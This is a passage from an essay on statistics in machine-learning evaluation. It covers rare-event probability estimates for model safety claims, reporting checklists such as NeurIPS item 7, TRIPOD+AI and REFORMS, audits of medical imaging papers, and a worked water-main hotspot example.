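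Their method first trains an altered copy of the model to produce the event more often, then corrects for the alteration. For events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 10 million, 128 samples from the altered copy were typically enough to put 95% of estimates within a factor of about 15 of these references. However, the appearance of a particular token is rarely harmful in itself. For realistic failures, such as an agent deleting important data, no comparable shortcut exists, and the accuracy of the estimates is much harder to check.

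### What an estimate can support in a safety claim

A well-tested method might estimate that a model produces a particular kind of output about once in 50 million answers to prompts from a stated distribution. For 100 million answers to prompts from the same distribution, this suggests an average of about two such outputs. If 95% of the method's estimates were within a factor of ten on events with known probabilities, the average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 20. A developer can compare that range with the number of such outputs it considers tolerable.

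The range is valid only if the method is as accurate on the harmful output as it was on the test events. That is a large assumption at present, because Parulekar and Liu used models with at most four layers, and Yang and colleagues' largest model had about 2.6 billion parameters. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds on harmful behaviour.

The claim also applies only to the specified inputs. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, and the rule of three relies on the same assumption. Suppose attackers succeed in 1% of their attempts, other users never trigger the output, and one user in 100,000 is an attacker. The overall probability is one in 10 million. If the share of attackers rises to one in 1,000, the probability rises to one in 100,000, although the model has not changed. More test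 prompts from the original population would make the original estimate more precise but would not account for this change in users.

Even when the two distributions match, a small test set can miss a rare group of prompts that appears in real use and has a high failure rate. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* analyses the errors of Jones and colleagues' forecast and finds that it usually overestimates risk, which is the safer direction, but can underestimate it when the test set contains none of these prompts. The paper proposes further training that makes a model's failures easier to forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) cautions that forecasts may improve either because the training makes the worst failures milder or because it makes the fitted line more accurate.

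A developer can allow for some difference between testing and use by assuming that no input is more than c times as common in real use as in the test distribution. The probability of the unwanted output in real use is then at most c times the tested probability. If c is 1,000, a tested probability of one in a billion becomes at most one in a million. But attackers search for inputs that work and then repeat them, so a prompt that was almost absent from the test distribution can become common within days, and no modest value of c is safe. Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution wide enough to give every possible input at least some probability. An estimate above zero would then show that dangerous inputs exist, but a developer would still need to know how often people send them to calculate the rate in real use.

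## What journals and conferences ask authors to report, and what authors report

Readers can correct a weak comparison only if the paper reports the numbers they need. They need the number of seeds to turn a standard deviation into a confidence interval, and the number of events to put an interval around recall. Conferences, journals and individual researchers have written checklists to get authors to report such details. Four recent checklists differ in what they cover and how binding they are.

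### Who issues the rules, and whether they bind

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, introduced its checklist in 2021, taking some of the wording from an earlier reproducibility checklist (NeurIPS, 2021). The current version has 16 items, and item 7 covers statistical significance (NeurIPS, 2026). The organisers reject any paper that lacks the checklist without reviewing it. Authors must therefore answer item 7, but they may answer "No" and omit error bars if they explain why. The template lists the amount of computation required as an acceptable reason.

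*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items to report for models that predict a diagnosis or a future health outcome. Collins and colleagues developed the items through two surveys, with 170 and 200 respondents, and a consensus meeting. Authors have to follow the statement only where a journal or funder enforces it, and Collins and colleagues urge both to do so. They describe it as a minimum for reporting, not a guide to designing a study or a measure of its quality.

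*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a 32-item checklist for studies in any field that use a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. A group of 19 researchers agreed on the items. The checklist is voluntary, although journals can require it. It does not cover the typical NeurIPS paper, which aims to improve a method, and Kapoor and colleagues expect it to be less useful in searches for new materials.

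The fourth checklist is a set of six recommendations that Williams published in March 2026. They are not binding, and he presents them as a contribution to future guidelines.

| | NeurIPS, item 7 | TRIPOD+AI | REFORMS | Williams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Compulsory to answer, but a justified "No" is acceptable | Only where a journal or funder requires it | Only where a journal requires it | None |
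| Seeds | State whether the error bars cover them; no minimum | Not named | Not named | Identify the sources of variation; no minimum |
| Intervals | Error bars, intervals or tests for the main claims | Confidence intervals, including for key subgroups | Uncertainty estimates, with their method | Inferences from a suitable test |
| Paired comparison | Not named | Not named | Not named | Built into the recommended tests |
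| Baselines | Not named | Cite existing models | Justify the choice | Not named |
| Rare events | Not named | Event counts, thresholds and any class-imbalance methods | Justify the metric | Choose a loss that suits the application |

### Seeds and error bars

Item 7 is the most detailed of the four on error bars. Authors should state which source of variation the bars capture, how they calculated them, what they assumed, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. Following this item would have prevented several of the ambiguities in the language-model benchmarks, where the number after "±" could be either.

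But item 7 sets no minimum number of runs. Authors can answer "Yes" if they report error bars of one standard error, labeled as such, or of two standard errors. Bars of two standard errors are preferable to a confidence interval based on an unverified assumption of normality. With three seeds and normally distributed scores, bars of two standard errors contain the true mean only 82% of the time, and bars of one standard error 58%.

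The main TRIPOD+AI checklist does not mention seeds. This is reasonable for its usual subject, a single fitted model, but it is a gap when authors claim that one learning method beats another.

REFORMS is less specific about uncertainty. According to the project's website, *REFORMS* (2024), authors should give enough detail about metrics and uncertainty for readers to judge whether the authors' choices were valid. Kapoor and colleagues chose not to take sides in unresolved debates about methods, which is probably why the checklist does not prescribe a test or a number of runs.

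### Paired comparisons and baselines

Williams criticises item 7 because it mainly covers error bars for each method separately, which do not account for pairing. In the six matched runs described earlier, bars of two standard errors would run from 0.50 to 0.66 for the baseline and from 0.52 to 0.71 for the new model. This overlap suggests no clear difference, but the interval for the paired difference lay entirely above zero.

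Williams also advises authors to choose one reference method and compare every other method with it. With ten methods, this means nine comparisons instead of 45, so a Bonferroni correction would require p < 0.0056 for each instead of p < 0.0011. His six points omit this advice, as well as how to choose the reference, how many seeds to run and how many comparisons to disclose.

The choice of baseline needs its own rule because a weak baseline makes any new method look good. Berrar describes earlier findings that new methods often stop beating established ones after a more thorough search for training settings. REFORMS partly addresses this problem by requiring authors to justify their baselines. None of the four requires a simple baseline, such as the historical average that matched the leading models in Cook County.

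### Rare events

A NeurIPS paper could satisfy item 7 of the checklist by reporting error bars on accuracy from a test set of 100,000 cases, without stating that only three were events. Authors who follow TRIPOD+AI state the number of outcome events in each analysis, justify the sample size and explain how they chose any threshold. A reader can use the number of events to calculate a confidence interval for recall, even if the authors did not.

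Collins and colleagues also ask authors who adjusted for class imbalance to report how they did so and whether they recalibrated the model afterwards. Suppose a developer duplicates the events until they make up half of the training data instead of 1%. This multiplies the odds of an event by 99, so a well-fitted model would predict a risk of 50% for a patient whose true risk is 1%, and 84% for a patient whose true risk is 5%. The ranking of patients could stay the same, in which case the AUROC would not show that the predicted risks were too high.

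Duplicating events can do more damage if the developer does it before splitting the data. The REFORMS website cites a study by Vandewiele and colleagues that found widespread errors of this kind in the prediction of premature births. If each event appears ten times and 80% of the data go into training, the chance that an event in the test set has no copy in training is 0.2⁹, less than one in a million. The model can then recognise events from its training data, so its measured recall is a poor guide to its recall on new events. REFORMS has a section on such leakage, where authors must argue that their study avoids its main forms.

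TRIPOD+AI lists discrimination, calibration and clinical utility as examples of what to measure, but does not mention recall, precision or a fixed number of cases to act on. Authors could follow it and report only an AUROC and a calibration plot, from which a reader could not work out how many of the flagged patients had the event.

### Audits of published papers

The most direct evidence on what authors report comes from medical imaging. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou et al., 2024) examined all 221 papers on segmentation (marking a structure, such as a tumour, on a scan) at the 2023 MICCAI conference. More than half did not assess the variability of performance, and only one (0.5%) gave a confidence interval.

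Christodoulou and colleagues then estimated the missing confidence intervals. Most papers used the Dice score, which measures how much the marked area overlaps the true one. Using results from 56 earlier competitions, the researchers confirmed that a quadratic function of the mean Dice score approximates the score's standard deviation well. The reconstructed 95% intervals had a median width of 0.03, three times the median gap between the best method and the runner-up. In more than 60% of papers, the runner-up's mean lay inside the best method's interval.

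That last figure does not show that 60% of the wins were doubtful, because the two methods usually ran on the same scans and so the comparison should be paired. Suppose each method's Dice score has a standard deviation of 0.10 across 100 scans and the winner leads by 0.01. If the two methods' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 0.010, and with no prior preference for either method, the probability that the winner is really no better is about 16%. If the correlation is 0.9, the standard error is 0.0045 and the probability is about 1.3%.

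In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou and colleagues (2025) combined published results with an empirical estimate of how similarly two models behave on the same cases, and used a Bayesian model to calculate the probability that each claim of better performance was false. More than 80% of papers that introduced a method claimed that it outperformed others. The probability of a false claim was above 5% in 86% of classification papers and 53% of segmentation papers.

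These percentages are the shares of papers that passed a 5% threshold, not the shares of claims that were false. A paper with a probability of 6% counts the same as one with 40%. But the estimate leaves out variation between training runs, which Sanchez and colleagues later added. Including it makes small gains even less convincing.

Evidence from other fields, including Zeng and colleagues' survey of biomedical journals, is consistent but less direct. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, which proposes a checklist for studies of medical text summarisation, cites a 2025 review in which 211 of 216 studies mentioned no reporting standard and 192 had a high risk of bias. Most of those studies had tasks other than predicting events, and authors can report well without citing a standard. Williams's finding of one satisfactory comparison in five reviewed papers is only anecdotal evidence about machine-learning conferences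 in general.

### The case against heavier requirements

Ben Recht, a machine-learning researcher, sharply criticizes the NeurIPS rules in *Standard error of what now* (2025). In 2021, the checklist had a single line on statistics, which he considers a fair question because some methods give stable results and others vary wildly. By 2025, the whole checklist had doubled to about 3,800 words. Recht calls statistics "a bunch of arbitrary rules we use for approval" and notes that nobody has shown that the additions improve the papers.

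He is right that the evidence is missing. Kapoor and colleagues cite studies in which checklists improved reporting, but fuller reporting does not necessarily make findings more reliable. Zeng and colleagues also found invalid tests in biomedical journals with strict statistical policies. Requiring authors to report a test does little good if they choose the wrong one and reviewers do not notice.

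Recht's second argument is that when a language model takes a small test, such as a 15-question mathematics exam, solving even one hard problem is interesting, and readers can check the answers themselves. This is a good reason not to require a p-value for the claim that a model *can* do something. The same reasoning applies to harmful outputs, where one example proves that they are possible. But it doesn't justify omitting a statistical test for the claim that one training method beats another by three points. When Hochlehnert and colleagues repeated such comparisons with more sampling seeds, several published gains disappeared.

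He also points out that the field's major advances, such as attention mechanisms and better optimisers, came from intuition, not significance tests. But thousands of teams later tried those ideas on their own problems, which tested them far more severely than error bars in the first paper could have. A hospital's risk score or a health department's list of neighbourhoods doesn't get that kind of testing before someone acts on it. Recht accepts statistical tests for approving drugs, and a clinical predictor is more like a drug than like a new optimiser.

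A more practical objection is that repeated training takes too much compute. A comparison of ten methods on six datasets takes 60 training runs with one seed and 600 with ten. For the largest models, even a second run may be infeasible. Authors who cannot repeat training can limit their claim to the fitted models and give a paired interval over the test cases. They can also publish each model's prediction for every test case, so that readers can calculate other metrics and run their own tests. Recht's complaint that NeurIPS has detailed rules for error bars but does not require code is convincing here, because code and predictions would often be more useful to a reader than another sentence about normality.

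Authors can also come to meet requirements mechanically. Berrar notes that some leading journals and conferences tell reviewers to check for a significance test, and that p < 0.05 often helps decide whether a paper is accepted. Authors then have a reason to keep trying comparisons until one passes, and the published gains will on average be too large. An interval for the paired difference is a better requirement because it shows the size of the gain and remains informative when it includes zero, but it helps only if reviewers accept papers whose intervals include zero. Williams's last recommendation is to think, and he would let authors depart from standard guidance if they justify it.

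A compulsory metric would mislead on some tasks. R-squared, which Chicco and colleagues recommend for every field, would have favoured the model that missed all ten hotspots on the 1,000-cell map. None of the four checklists imposes a metric, and the better ones require authors to explain their choice. This freedom also lets authors pick a metric after seeing the results. TRIPOD+AI requires them to say whether they registered the study and prepared a protocol, which lets readers check whether they chose the metric beforehand.

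### A specimen report

The necessary details take little space to report. Suppose a water company divides a city into 1,000 cells and trains a model to predict how many water mains will burst in each cell next year. The company wants to know whether the model finds hotspots better than a simple average of past bursts.

| Entry | What the company reports | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A cell with at least five bursts in the test year | The company replaces mains at this level, so the threshold reflects a real decision. |
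| Event count | 40 of 1,000 cells (4%) | The number of events limits how precisely anyone can measure recall. |
| K | 50 cells, the number that crews can survey in a year | A K set by the budget cannot be chosen to favour the model. |
| Baseline | Average of past bursts, with the number of years tuned on earlier data | The model has to beat a well-tuned spreadsheet to justify its cost. |
| Average error | MAE 0.80 (baseline 0.84); RMSE 1.52 (baseline 1.47) | Planners who order pipes need accurate numbers as well as a good ranking. |
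| Tail recall in the top 50 | 0.65 (baseline 0.55) | This is the share of hotspots that crews would reach. |
| Precision at 50 | 0.52 (baseline 0.44), with a maximum of 0.80 | This is the share of surveys that would find a hotspot, and only 40 exist. |
| Seeds | Ten, finding 24 to 28 hotspots each; the baseline always finds 22 | The range shows whether one lucky run could explain the gain. |
| Paired difference in recall | 0.10, with a 95% interval of −0.05 to 0.25 | The decision depends on the gain over the baseline, not on either score alone. |
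| Interval method | Normal approximation, combining variation across hotspots and across seeds | Readers need to know which sources of variation the interval covers. |
| Comparisons | Three models against the baseline, on recall only; the corrected interval is −0.09 to 0.29 | The best of three models can look good by chance. |

The interval for the difference comes from a typical run. Of the 40 hotspots, 19 are on both lists, 7 are only on the model's, 3 are only on the baseline's, and 11 are on neither. The difference in recall is (7 − 3)/40, or 0.10, with a standard error of 0.078 across the 40 hotspots. Recall also varies between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.029 for a single run and 0.009 for the mean of ten runs. The combined standard error is √(0.078² + 0.009²), or about 0.079.

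If the company had calculated its interval from the seeds alone, it would have reported a gain of 0.08 to 0.12. That would satisfy item 7 of the NeurIPS checklist, provided the company stated what the interval covered. The model beat the baseline with every seed, but all ten runs used the same 40 test hotspots, so more seeds would not show whether it would also beat the baseline on next year's hotspots.

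With no prior preference for either method, the probability that the model is really no better than the baseline is about 10%, before allowing for the choice among three models. This would count as a high probability of a false claim in the 2025 imaging audit. The company might still reasonably use the model if it costs little to run, since it is more likely to help than to harm, but it should not announce that the model outperforms the average.

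The calculation also treats the hotspots as independent. If several lie along the same old pipe, the company should resample whole districts, which would probably widen the interval. Narrowing the interval to ±0.10 would take about 95 hotspots, or two to three test years at the present rate. Testing on several years would also show how much the gain varies from year to year.
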